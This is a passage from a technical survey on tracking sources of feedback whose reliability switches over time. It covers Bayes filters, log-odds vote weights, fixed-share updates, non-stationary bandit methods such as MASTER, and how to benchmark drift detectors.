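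Trusting a poor adviser too much was worse than having no advice, while inferring the adviser's quality was almost as good as knowing it. An agent that expected switches in quality lost at most 0.3 points when none came. When Asmar and Kochenderfer changed the adviser's quality in a pursuit task called Tag, the agent that expected switches recovered quickly after a fall in quality, while the agent that did not expect them adapted slowly.

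A wrong switch rate reduced the reward more when the agent had to ask for advice. In Tag, asking uses up a move. When the adviser answered at random, the agent that assumed the adviser's quality was fixed soon stopped asking. It averaged 0.33 requests per trial and a reward of −11.28. The agent that expected the quality to switch kept asking, to check whether the adviser had improved. It averaged 5.75 requests per trial and a reward of −12.64. Without advice, the average reward was −10.77.

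If requests are rare, a high assumed switch rate also erases what the agent has learned. In one test, the agent could make one request per trial, and trials lasted 32 steps on average. With five qualities and a switch rate of 0.05, only (1 − 0.05 × 5/4)³² = 13% of what the agent knew about the adviser remained after 32 steps. Its estimate of λ therefore stayed near 3.6, the average of the five possible values.

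An agent can also be too pessimistic about an adviser to learn how good the adviser is. In a version of RockSample where each request for advice deducted one point, the two agents that inferred the adviser's quality never asked, even when the adviser was excellent. An agent that assumed λ = 5 did ask, and earned 11.8 with the best adviser, compared with 10.2 without advice. Similarly, a system that stops deferring to an expert never sees the expert recover.

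### Cues that announce a switch

Asmar and Kochenderfer acknowledge that reliability often changes with events the agent could observe, such as new hardware or a change of operator, and leave this to future work. The Bayes filter can use such events if the switch rate varies from step to step.

Suppose we are 98% sure that our source is in the good regime when a new operator takes over. If a change of operator switches the regime 30% of the time, the probability of the good regime falls to 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 69% before any check. One wrong answer then lowers it to 36%. A filter that assumes a constant switching rate of 1% would still give the good regime a probability of 89% after the same answer.

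Other cues indicate the regime itself, such as the time of day for a radiologist or a robot's posture for its optical sensor. The type of task is also a cue if a source is good at one type and poor at another. The tracker can then keep a separate estimate for each type, so a change in the mix of tasks won't look like a change in the source. Parhizkar and colleagues describe a hidden Markov trust model by Liu and Datta that uses the circumstances of each interaction as its observations. Liu and Datta argue that models based only on past outcomes work poorly when a partner changes rarely or in hidden patterns.

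The switch rate for each cue also has to be estimated from observed switches. If a designer divides 40 switches among four types of event, each rate is estimated from about ten switches and has a relative error of about 32%. It is therefore better to start with one or two types of event that have a plausible connection to the source's reliability.

### Where the model can be wrong

The tracker discounts past evidence too quickly if the assumed switch rate is too high, and reacts too slowly to switches if it is too low. For example, with an assumed rate of 0.2, the probability the Bayes filter assigns to the source being good stays below 72%, even after the source has been good for a thousand steps.

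A constant rate is also wrong if the chance of a switch depends on how long the regime has lasted. Suppose an annotator's good spell always ends after 81 to 120 items, with each length equally likely. The chance of a switch is zero for the first 80 items, 2.5% at item 81, 9% at item 110 and 100% at item 120. A constant-rate model with the same average length assumes 1% at every item, so it overestimates the probability of fatigue during the first 80 items and then detects the switch too slowly. The algorithm of Adams and MacKay can use the correct probabilities because it already stores the time since the last switch. The two-state Bayes filter would have to store this time as well. But estimating how the chance changes over a regime requires data on many more switches than estimating a single rate.

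A tracker with a fixed list of regimes cannot represent a new one. If our source falls to 30% accuracy, the two-regime filter assigns a very high probability to the bad regime and still forecasts an accuracy of at least 60%. Adding an unknown regime whose accuracy could be anything addresses this. Suppose its prior probability is 1%. If we consider only the unknown regime and the known bad one, the unknown regime's probability is 34% after 30 checks with nine correct, and 74% after 40 checks with twelve correct. If the new regime ends sooner than that, the tracker will record it as an ordinary bad spell.

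## Learning from feedback whose current reliability is uncertain

If a tracker estimates that a source's next answer has an 80% chance of being correct, the learner can turn that estimate into a weight that sets how much it updates on the answer. This works well as long as the estimate is up to date. Other methods limit the learner's losses without estimating reliability, but their guarantees weaken as switches become more frequent.

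### From reliability to a vote weight

Suppose several sources answer the same yes-or-no question. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and each source errs independently and as often on one as on the other. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" from a source with reliability p multiplies the odds of "yes" by p/(1 − p), and a "no" divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, so each vote has the weight

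w = ln(p/(1 − p))

The learner adds w for each "yes", subtracts it for each "no", and answers "yes" if the total is positive. If the reliabilities are correct, no other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors on average.

| Reliability | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 |

One source that is right 90% of the time outweighs five opposing sources that are each right 60% of the time, but not six. A source that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no". The trust weights in the Monitor-Trust-Regulator design range from 0 to 1, so a learner that uses them can ignore a misleading source but can't reverse its advice.

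The weight grows without limit as p approaches 1. If a source got its last ten answers right, estimating p as the fraction of correct answers gives the source an infinite weight, and no number of other sources could overrule it. Adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong one to the count gives an estimate of 11/12 and a weight of 2.4.

### What an outdated weight costs

Suppose a source falls from 90% to 10% correct, perhaps because an adviser has started to mislead on purpose. Until the tracker detects the change, it keeps giving the source a weight of +2.2 when the correct weight is −2.2. The learner then treats each answer as strong evidence for a claim that is probably false.

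The table shows the effect when the learner also hears from two steady sources that are right 70% of the time. Each has a weight of 0.85, for a total of 1.69.

| Change in the source | Outdated weight | Correct weight | Accuracy with outdated weight | Accuracy with correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 10% | 2.20 | −2.20 | 10% | 90% |
| 90% to 60% | 2.20 | 0.41 | 60% | 74% |
| 60% to 90% | 0.41 | 2.20 | 87% | 90% |

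At a weight of 2.20, the source determines the answer even when the two steady sources agree with each other, but at 0.41 it does so only when they disagree. The steady sources are both right 49% of the time and disagree 42% of the time, so once the source's reliability has fallen to 60%, the correct weight of 0.41 gives an accuracy of 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.6 ≈ 74%.

A tracker loses 14 percentage points per answer when it is late to detect a fall in our example source's reliability, but only 3 when it is late to detect a recovery. With these companion sources, the tracker should therefore be quicker to lower its trust in the example source than to raise it.

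The length of the window determines how long the loss lasts. After the source's reliability falls from 90% to 10%, the fraction correct in a window of 50 takes about 25 checks to drop below one half. A learner that relies on this source alone follows its answers until then and makes about twenty more errors than if it had reversed them at once. If the learner also uses the two steady sources, the loss shrinks after only four checks, because the estimate has fallen enough for those two to outweigh this source whenever they agree. This raises the accuracy from 10% to 53%.

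### Soft weights, hard filtering and a fixed weight

The examples so far use soft weights, which change gradually with the estimate. Hard filtering instead uses a source only while the tracker classifies it as good. The simplest alternative is a fixed weight based on the source's average reliability, which is 75% for our source.

Suppose the learner can follow either our source or a steady one that is right 70% of the time, and must choose before it can check the next answer. If it always knew our source's regime, it would be right 80% of the time. With a fixed weight, it always follows our source and is right 75% of the time. The table compares this with hard filtering, using the best window for each switch rate.

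| Switch rate | Window | Hard filtering | Fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19 | about 78% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 7 | about 76% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 74.5% | 75% |

At s = 0.2, the filter rejects our source unless its last two answers were correct. But when the filter rejects it, its next answer is still right 71% of the time because it may have recovered, so the learner is left with the steady source, which is slightly less accurate. Soft weights avoid this mistake by giving our source a weight of 1.25 after two correct answers and 0.90 otherwise, both above the steady source's 0.85.

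Soft weights based on correct forecasts never do worse on average than a fixed weight, but the fraction correct in a recent window is not a correct forecast. When we use a window of ten to estimate our source's current reliability, the typical error is 14 percentage points at s = 0.01, 16 at s = 0.05 and 19 at s = 0.2, compared with 15 if we always assume 75%.

The remedy is to move the estimate only part of the way from the average towards the fraction of correct answers in the window. For a window of ten, it is best to move about 55% of the way when the switch rate s is 0.01 and 23% when it is 0.2. If all ten answers are correct, the estimates are then 89% and 81%. The typical error falls to about 11 percentage points at the lower switch rate, but only to just under 15 at the higher one.

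The fixed weight is therefore the better choice when switches are frequent and the designer can't calibrate the forecasts. It also does no harm when every plausible weight leads to the same decision. If the two steady sources in the earlier example were right 80% of the time, our source would only break ties between them in either regime.

### Fixed share

A learner can also judge sources by their losses, without estimating how reliable each one is. The simplest such rule starts with equal weights and multiplies a source's weight by a constant below 1 each time that source is wrong. This works well if one source is best throughout. But a source that has been good for a long time has so much more weight than the others that, if it then becomes unreliable, they need just as long to catch up.

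The fixed-share update, which Herbster and Warmuth published in 1998, adds a second step. After reducing the weights for errors, each source gives away a fraction α of its weight to the others. With two sources A and B, this is

new weight of A = (1 − α)A + αB

This sharing step has the same form as the first step of the Bayes filter, with α in place of the switch rate. It keeps every source's weight from becoming too small to recover.

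Suppose the learner halves the weight of a wrong source and sets α to 0.05. A is always right and B always wrong on the first ten questions, and the reverse is true after that. The table shows A's share of the total weight.

| Questions since the change | A's share without sharing | A's share with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 79% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 64% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 48% |
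| 10 | 50% | 10% |

With sharing, B has the larger weight after three questions instead of eleven. But the learner never puts all the weight on A, so if it picks a source at random in proportion to the weights, it picks the wrong one about 10% of the time even after a long stable period.

The method comes with a limit on regret, the loss beyond that of a stated comparison strategy. Here the comparison strategy always follows the better source, even though that source changes at a rate s. If the learner sets α to s and chooses the best penalty for errors, its regret per question over a long record is at most about

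√(H(s)/2), where H(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s)

The guaranteed limit on regret is 0.17 at s = 0.01, 0.32 at s = 0.05 and 0.50 at s = 0.2. Flipping a coin to choose between two sources, one right and one wrong, also gives a regret of 0.50. At the highest of these rates, the guarantee is therefore no better than guessing, although the method may do better on a particular record.

### A test on simulated radar search

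Fixed share requires knowing how every source did on each question. A drone that searches for people with radar can meet this condition, because it can run several detection programs on the same radar return. In *SEArch*, Khial, Mhaisen and colleagues (2026) simulated such a drone choosing among four programs, each suited to a different kind of scene. They assumed that every program's loss is available to the drone after each measurement.

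The selector gives more weight to programs with lower total losses and uses the latest loss to predict the next one. One version keeps the whole history, while a windowed version discards it every 30 steps. Each mission lasted 150 steps, and the results are averages over ten runs.

| Changes of scene | Reduction in regret from windowing |
|---|---|
| One | 72% |
| Five | 57% |
| Five, irregularly spaced | 70% |

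The fall from 72% to 57% fits the expectation that a window helps less when regimes are short. But the irregular sequence also had five changes and lost almost none of the benefit, so the number of changes alone does not explain the difference. Khial and colleagues give no margin of error for these percentages.

A separate test kept the 30-step window and varied the length of the scenes.

| Steps per scene | Changes | Regret of the windowed version |
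|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 14.96 |
| 30 | 4 | 6.46 |
| 50 | 2 | 5.57 |

Khial and colleagues conclude that the window should match the shortest expected scene. But the result for 30 steps may be too favorable, because the selector restarts at fixed times. When scenes last 30 steps, each restart coincides with a scene change, which wouldn't happen on a real flight.

Noise also reduced the windowed version's advantage. In a scenario with three changes, it had 42% less regret than the full-history version when the noise in the losses had a standard deviation of 0.05, but only 13% less at 0.4. More noise lengthens the resolution time, so each scene provides less usable evidence. In another test with three changes and four programs, the windowed version had more regret than the full-history version (3.66 compared with 2.31). The size of the benefit depends on the setup, and the claim in the paper's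 abstract is only "up to 30%".

### Seeing only the chosen option's outcome

A learner choosing among sources of feedback often sees only how well the chosen source performed. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the gambler who chooses among slot machines and sees only what the chosen machine pays. The options are often called arms.

Cheng, Zhou and Ji (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs*, compare seeing the outcome of one option per round with seeing the outcomes of all options. With K options and T rounds, the lowest possible worst-case regret against the best single option grows like √(TK) in the first case and √(T ln K) in the second. For ten options, the first is about twice the second, ignoring constants.

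The difference is larger if each switch between options adds to the learner's loss. Regret over T rounds then grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T, or roughly 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds. Extra observations of other options don't improve this rate until there are about T^(2/3) of them, or 10,000 in this example.

The learner can correct for missing outcomes by dividing each observed loss by the probability of choosing the source it came from and counting unobserved losses as zero. *Optimal Tracking in Prediction with Expert Advice* (2022) uses this correction to extend a tracking method to bandit problems. If the learner chooses a source 10% of the time and sees a loss of 1, it records a loss of 10. The recorded loss is correct on average, but its variance is 9 even if the true loss is always 1.

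The problem is harder when options change, because the learner rarely tries an option that used to be poor. It soon detects a decline in the option it uses most, but it can miss an improvement in a source it has rejected, such as an expert to whom a system no longer defers. If it takes 22 checks to show that our source has recovered, and the learner tries it on one step in twenty, detecting the recovery takes about 440 steps.

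Xiaojin Zhang (2026) proves in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* that less noisy feedback makes each option easier to assess, but that the learner must still monitor options that may improve while it isn't using them.

### Windows and discounts for bandits

Garivier and Moulines analyzed two methods for this problem in 2011. Their sliding-window method gives each option a score, made up of its average reward over the last τ steps and a bonus for uncertainty:

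score = average + √(ξ ln τ / N)

N is the number of times the learner chose the option within the window, and ξ is a constant that controls how much the learner explores. The learner picks the option with the highest score.

Suppose τ is 50 and ξ is 0.6. The learner used source A 45 times and found it right 36 times, and used source B five times and found it right three times. A's score is 0.80 + 0.23 = 1.03 and B's is 0.60 + 0.69 = 1.29, so the learner tries B next. As earlier trials of B drop out of the window, B's count N falls and its bonus rises, so the learner keeps returning to B without a separate schedule. The discounted version works similarly but gradually gives old rewards less weight, like an exponential average.

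Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, report that regret in Garivier and Moulines's setting is of order √T if the best option changes a fixed number of times. To set the window or discount, the designer has to know roughly how often changes happen.

### The variation budget

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi do not count changes. They add up the largest change in any option's average reward from each step to the next and limit the total to a variation budget, V. A single jump of 0.3 uses as much of the budget as a slow drift by the same amount. They prove that every method's worst-case regret is at least

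C(KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

for some constant C, and that a suitable method comes close to this rate if it knows V.

The proof divides time into blocks. In each block, a new random draw makes one option slightly better than the others, so nothing the learner found out in earlier blocks helps. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) gives a short version of the proof. If a block lasts τ steps and the better option leads by √(K/τ), the difference is too small to detect reliably before the block ends, and the learner loses about √(Kτ) in reward per block.

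With two options, 10,000 steps and a budget of 3 for total change, the hardest blocks last about 280 steps and the better option leads by 0.084. This gives about 36 blocks, and that many changes of 0.084 use up the budget. Shorter blocks would allow more changes, but each would have to be smaller and would matter less.

### Why the guarantees become empty

These results are most useful when changes become rarer over time, because the regret per step then approaches zero. A source that switches at a constant rate doesn't meet this condition. Each switch of our source uses 0.3 of the budget, so V = 0.3sT on average, and the lower bound becomes

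C(0.3Ks)^(1/3) T

The learner's total shortfall from the best possible performance grows in proportion to T, the length of the record, so a longer record no longer brings the learner closer to that performance. Besbes and colleagues reach the same conclusion whenever the budget for total change grows in proportion to time. No method can avoid this, since even the Bayes filter keeps making errors after each switch.

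Guarantees based on the number of changes, L, have the same problem. The best ones limit the regret over T steps to about √(LT). With L = sT, this is √s × T, or 0.1 per step at s = 0.01. But the learner that always followed our source instead of the steady 70% one was right 75% of the time when 80% was possible, so its regret was 0.05 per step without any tracking. The guarantee improves on that only if the source switches less than once in 400 steps, and constants and logarithms make the real condition stricter.

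### MASTER

A designer seldom knows L or V. In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, Wei and Luo (2021) introduced MASTER, which requires neither. It adds a schedule and two tests to an existing learning algorithm that works well when nothing changes. The existing algorithm must supply an optimistic forecast, which the best option's average reward should not exceed as long as conditions stay the same.

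1. Divide time into blocks whose lengths are powers of two, and run one copy of the algorithm for the whole block.
2. Start shorter copies at random times within the block. Shorter copies are more numerous but cover less of the block in total.
3. At each step, follow the shortest copy scheduled for that step and pause the others.
4. Restart everything if a copy earns much more than the lowest optimistic forecast so far, because some option must have improved.
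5. Also restart if the average reward falls far below the forecasts, because the options in use must have become worse.

The short copies start without any history, so they try options that the long copy has rejected and can detect whether those options have improved. A block of 1,024 steps, for instance, has 64 possible slots for 16-step copies. With the usual settings, MASTER fills each slot with probability 1/8, so about eight of these copies run.

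Wei and Luo gave a regret bound of order √(LT) or V^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T, whichever is smaller, up to logarithms. This is the best possible rate even for a method given L and V in advance. They also extended the result beyond bandits to problems in which actions affect later states. For those problems, fixed windows, discounts and planned restarts had reached only a bound of order L^(1/3)T^(2/3). With L = 10 and a million steps, that is about 21,500, compared with 3,200 for √(LT), before constants and logarithms.

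### Why MASTER's tests may never trigger

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, examined the constants that such rates leave out. The second of MASTER's tests compares the average shortfall in reward with a threshold of at least

18(log₂ T + 1) ln(T/δ) / √T

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. For 100,000 steps, this is more than 11 even if δ is close to 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the shortfall can never exceed 1, and the test can't trigger whatever happens. The threshold for detecting an improvement is three times as high.

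Gerogiannis and colleagues conclude that the tests need at least 1.24 billion steps. This figure comes from the stricter test. Under the formula above, the other test could trigger from about 80 million steps in the most favorable case. With the functions that Wei and Luo proposed for bandits, the minimum is 143 billion steps even for two options. MASTER's regret bound also exceeds T, the largest possible regret, until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴.

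They then ran MASTER on a bandit with five options for 100,000 steps. In 4,000 runs for each setting, it never detected a change. Its regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarted at random with 5% probability at each step.

Methods with ordinary change detectors did better. The table shows how many changes one of them reported when the true changes were evenly spaced. Moderate changes shifted some options' average rewards by 0.1 to 0.4. In the hard case, the worst option became the best by a margin of 0.005 to 0.05.

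| True changes | Steps per regime | Reported, moderate changes | Reported, hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,100 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 101 | 980 | 69.5 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 136.9 | 83.8 |
| 3,163 | 32 | 98.5 | 148.4 |

When regimes lasted 32 steps and changes were moderate, the detector reported about 3% as many changes as occurred, and some of those reports may have been false alarms. A working detector therefore solves MASTER's practical problem at low switch rates, but it doesn't solve the problem of fast switching.

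A follow-up by Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, cites a more basic difficulty, a recently identified error in the regret analysis of MASTER that invalidates the published proof. Such an error would leave the guarantee unproven, though not necessarily false.

Their own method, DAL, combines any ordinary bandit algorithm with a change detector and forced trials. It tries each option in a small test set at regular intervals to detect when a rejected option improves. When the detector detects a change, the algorithm restarts from scratch. DAL outperformed MASTER and other methods in their experiments on nine kinds of bandit problem. It doesn't require the number of changes in advance, but its guarantee holds only if the changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart.

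### Changes that matter for the decision

Some switches are not worth detecting because they don't change which source is best. If the only alternative to our source is right 50% of the time, our source is the better choice in both regimes, and a learner that restarts after every switch wastes effort. If the alternative is right 70% of the time, each switch changes the best choice.

*A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) presents a method whose regret over N steps with K options is at most a constant times √(K(S + 1)N) ln²(KN), where S counts only changes in which option is best. With two options, ten changes and a million steps, the logarithmic factor raises the bound to about 987,000 even if the constant is 1, while the largest possible regret is a million.

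Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, go further and ignore changes in which option is best when those changes cause little loss. An option has incurred significant regret once its total shortfall over some interval of n steps reaches about √(Kn), where K is the number of options. A change counts as significant only when every option has incurred significant regret since the last significant change. Their method drops options that have incurred significant regret and retries them at scheduled times, in case they have improved.

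In its bad regime, our source is 10 percentage points worse than the 70% rival, so its shortfall after n steps is 0.1n. With two options, this reaches √(2n) after 200 steps. At s = 0.01, only about one bad regime in seven lasts that long, so the learner can usually stay with our source until it recovers. But the shortfall accumulates across regimes, averaging 0.05 per step in the long run, so it still reaches √(2n) after about 800 steps.

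*Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (Peng, 2026) applies a similar idea to a network of learners that must agree on one option. Rewards can differ between learners and change locally. If an option gets better for one group of users and worse for another, the changes may cancel out and leave the best common choice the same.

In Peng's method, every learner tries each remaining option equally often and in random order at regular intervals, and the learners share their results. The network changes its choice only if these new results show another option is better on average. It doesn't test for local changes. In a simulation with 249 local changes and no change in the best common option, this method had a regret of 180. Two methods that reacted to local changes had regrets of about 18,000 and 19,000.

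This simulation was designed to make the local changes cancel out, which is the worst case for the other methods. The gap was much smaller in a test based on real film ratings, where a version of Peng's method for gradual drift had a regret of 2,710, compared with 3,053 for the best competing detector, which also monitored the network's average. That detector wrongly changed the common choice in every run, while Peng's method never did.

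However, ignoring short changes can delay the response to lasting ones. Peng considers an option that is best on average but becomes worse than its rival for half of each cycle. A monitor that uses only data from less than half a cycle receives the same data during such a period as it would after a lasting change. It is therefore at least as likely to switch wrongly during that period as it is to switch quickly when the other option has become better for good. Using data from at least half a cycle can prevent these errors, but the monitor then takes longer to respond to a lasting change.

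## Testing a tracker at different switching rates

A tracker that works when regimes last thousands of steps may fail when they last twenty, and an average score from a single test won't show this. The designer can check for it by running the tracker on a simulated source with known regimes and varying how often the source switches. Real data are useful for a second round of tests, but they rarely come with a record of when the source changed.

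### Simulating known regimes

1. Choose two accuracies and a switch rate. Draw the regimes at random, then draw each check as right or wrong according to the current regime, and hide the regimes from the tracker.
2. Repeat with switch rates from one switch per thousand steps or fewer up to one every two steps.
3. Repeat with smaller gaps between the regimes, such as 90% and 75%.
4. Choose the tracker's settings on separate streams and then leave them alone. If the tracker won't know the switch rate in use, choose one group of settings for all rates.
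5. Run the tracker and the baselines on the same new streams.
6. Plot the error against κ, the number of switches per resolution time, with a logarithmic scale for κ.

Pambukyan and Nersisyan compared fixed windows with the Bayes filter on a similar grid of 28 combinations of noise level and switch rate, with κ between 0.0001 and 0.1.

Sources with the same κ should be about equally hard to track. For example, a tracker that adapts well should have a similar error on our source at s = 0.01 and on one that alternates between 90% and 75% at s = 0.003. If it does much worse on the second source, its settings probably suit only large gaps or short regimes.

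One direction of switching can be more likely than the other. When Pambukyan and Nersisyan made one direction three times as likely as the other at the same overall switch rate, the best window's error changed by at most 3.2% of its value for κ up to 0.03. Varying the switch rate and the gap first therefore makes sense.

### Baselines

The table gives the share of wrong verdicts about our source's current regime for four simple comparisons.

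| Switch rate | κ | Constant 75% | Latest check | Best fixed window | Bayes filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0018 | 50% | 35% | about 3% | about 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 50% | 35% | 12.4% | about 11% |
| 0.05 | 0.092 | 50% | 35% | 24.2% | about 23% |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 50% | 35% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

A tracker is useless if it does no better than always assuming the average reliability of 75%, since that assumption uses no information about the current regime. Comparing the tracker with an estimate from the latest check alone shows whether its memory helps. Comparing it with the best fixed window, chosen in hindsight for each switch rate, shows whether a more complicated method is worth using. Comparing it with the Bayes filter, which is given the true accuracies and switch rate, shows how much the tracker could still improve.

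At s = 0.01, the latest check and the Bayes filter are 24 percentage points apart, so a test can easily separate good trackers from poor ones. At s = 0.2 they are only three points apart, and a tracker with an error of 33% is doing nearly as well as possible.

The last row also tests the simulation. At s = 0.5, no tracker that uses only past and present checks can have an average error below 35%. If one appears to, the program is probably leaking information about the regimes or later checks.

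### How a good average hides failure after a switch

We compare windows of 19 and 50 checks on our source. For the second row, we assume that the previous regime was long, and we average over falls and recoveries.

| | Window of 19 | Window of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Error over all steps, s = 0.001 | 6% | 3% |
| Error in the first ten steps after a switch | 73% | 97% |
| Error over all steps, s = 0.01 | 12% | 18% |

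With one switch per thousand steps, the longer window is right 97% of the time overall, even though it is wrong 97% of the time in the ten steps after a switch. Those steps are only 1% of the record, so the errors in them have little effect on the average. When switches are ten times as frequent, the same slow reaction makes the longer window the worse choice.

A full report on a tracker therefore needs several measures:

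- The error over all steps is the share of wrong verdicts. For a tracker that reports a number, it is the typical distance between the estimated and true reliability.
- The error after a switch is the same figure for the first ten steps of each regime, with falls and recoveries counted separately.
- The detection delay is the number of observations between a switch and the moment the tracker reports it.
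- The false-alarm rate is the number of reported switches per thousand steps that match no real one.
- Task performance is how well the learner does with the tracker, compared with a fixed weight for the source.

The average delay can be misleading because it usually leaves out missed switches. When regimes last twenty steps, a detector that needs forty steps to report a fall in reliability will miss it, so even a slow detector's average delay looks short. The share of switches reported within ten steps avoids this problem because it counts missed switches as failures.

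### Deciding which alarms count

An alarm soon after a switch could be a detection or a coincidence. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, give each change a detection window of fixed length. The first alarm inside the window counts as a true detection, later ones count as repeated alarms, and any alarm outside a window counts as false. They do not penalize repeated alarms because these often refer to the same change.

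Counting an alarm as correct if it falls within a fixed window after a change works if changes are far apart. If each window lasts W steps and a change occurs with probability s at each step, an alarm at a random time falls inside at least one window with probability 1 − (1 − s)^W. For W = 100, this is 10% at s = 0.001, 63% at s = 0.01 and 99% at s = 0.05, so at s = 0.05 almost no alarm can count as false. The designer should shorten the window to a delay that would still be useful, and also score a detector that raises the same number of alarms at random times for comparison.

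Iovine and colleagues calculate a single score by multiplying the share of changes detected, the share of alarms that are not false (ignoring repeats), and one minus the average delay as a fraction of the window. A detector that catches 80% of changes, with 20% of its alarms false and an average delay of half the window, scores 0.32. So does one that catches only 40% of changes, with no false alarms and an average delay of a fifth of the window. These detectors would suit very different uses, so the separate figures are more informative than the combined score.

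The learner can also affect the result. Iovine and colleagues used three detectors to monitor the errors of several classifiers on the same data. They scored each detector by dividing the time between false alarms by the detection delay, then multiplying by the share of changes detected. A detector called DDM, which looks for a rise in the error rate, came first with one classifier (29.6, against 14.2 and 10.4 for the other detectors) and last with another (1.1, against 40.4 and 8.8). It is therefore best to test a tracker first on simulated checks and then with the learner it will be used with.

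### How many switches a test needs

If a tracker catches a share q of N switches within ten steps, the standard error of that share is √(q(1 − q)/N). It is largest when q is one half, which gives these requirements:

| Standard error | Switches needed | Steps at s = 0.001 | Steps at s = 0.01 | Steps at s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25 | 25,000 | 2,500 | 125 |
| 5 points | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
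| 2 points | 625 | 625,000 | 62,500 | 3,125 |
| 1 point | 2,500 | 2,500,000 | 250,000 | 12,500 |

Reporting separate figures for falls and recoveries requires twice as many switches. A long record with few switches can give a precise estimate of the error within regimes but little information about how the tracker responds to change.

Comparing two trackers on the same streams takes fewer switches than comparing them on separate streams, because only switches that one tracker catches and the other misses affect the comparison. If each tracker catches about half the switches and they differ on 20% of them, using the same streams takes 40% as many switches.

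Neighboring steps share most of their window, so wrong verdicts cluster, and treating each step as independent makes the result look more precise than it is. Pambukyan and Nersisyan calculated the error of each simulated run, then divided the standard deviation across runs by the square root of the number of runs. They used 40 runs of 250,000 steps, which together contain about 100,000 switches at s = 0.01, and chose the settings on ten other runs. Their standard errors were at most 0.03 percentage points.

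When a learner trains during the test, its random starting point affects the whole run, so more runs are needed even if each run has many switches. With only five runs, even the estimate of the spread between runs is uncertain by about 35%, compared with 16% for twenty runs.

### Common mistakes

Many tests contain only one or two switches per run. The phased test of the Monitor-Trust-Regulator design has two, so even five runs would include only ten. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 runs for each combination of change type and dataset, with one change at a random time in each run. A detection rate estimated from 50 changes has a standard error of up to seven percentage points. But each change follows a long stable period, so the test cannot show whether a detector can detect a second change soon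 after the first.

Another mistake is to choose a tracker's window using the answers in the test data. The best window in hindsight is a useful baseline, but nobody could have chosen it in advance. Cerqueira and colleagues avoid this mistake by testing each detector on one of seven datasets with settings chosen on the other six, and repeating this for every dataset. Most of their 14 detectors did better with these settings than with the default ones, so comparing a tuned new method with untuned alternatives is also unfair.

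Regular switch times can favor a tracker by accident. This may have happened with the drone selector of Khial and colleagues, which restarted on a fixed schedule. Random switch times prevent such coincidences. The designer should also test regular and bursty switching at the same average rate, since they can require different windows.

### The Electricity data set

The Electricity data set illustrates a further problem with real data. It contains 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market of New South Wales, and the task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall. Researchers have often used it to test methods that adapt to change, because consumption habits and seasons change over the two years it covers.

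Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, counted more than 40 such experiments and then tested the rule of predicting that the previous label will repeat. This rule was right 85.3% of the time. Always predicting a fall would be right about 58% of the time, and if the labels were independent, repeating the previous label would be right only 51% of the time.

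The rule works because price rises and falls come in runs. The direction repeats 85.3% of the time, so runs last almost seven records on average. A process with fixed rules and the same repetition rate would give the same score, so the rule can work even if price behavior never changes.

Žliobaitė also considered a classifier that uses only past labels and restarts at random times. Its accuracy rose from 58% without restarts to 85% with a restart after every record. The restarts helped because they made the classifier rely on the latest labels, not because they matched changes in the market. Only two of the 11 learning methods that Žliobaitė tested did better than repeating the previous label, and 11 of 17 published results did worse than that.

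In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) repeated the comparison with newer methods, several of which used Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, as their base.

| Method | Accuracy on Electricity |
|---|---|
| Most frequent label so far | 57.4% |
| Naive Bayes, no resets | 76.3% |
| Naive Bayes, reset when ADWIN reports a change | 82.3% |
| Naive Bayes, reset when DDM reports a change | 82.4% |
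| Previous label | 84.8% |
| Naive Bayes, reset every 60 records | 86.3% |
| Adaptive random forest, updated after every record | 88.3% |
| Adaptive random forest, updated every 50 records | 81.1% |

Resetting on a fixed schedule worked better than waiting for either detector. The adaptive random forest, which combines many decision trees and replaces those that get worse, did best. But it did worse than the previous-label rule when it had to wait for batches of 50 records, so much of its advantage seems to come from getting the latest labels immediately.

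Detectors did help on some other data. On a stream of insect measurements with abrupt changes, naive Bayes with ADWIN reached 63.2% accuracy, compared with 54.2% for scheduled resets and 25.0% for repeating the previous label. But Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that better accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a detector has found real changes. A simple way to test this is to replace the detector's alarms with the same number of alarms at random times.

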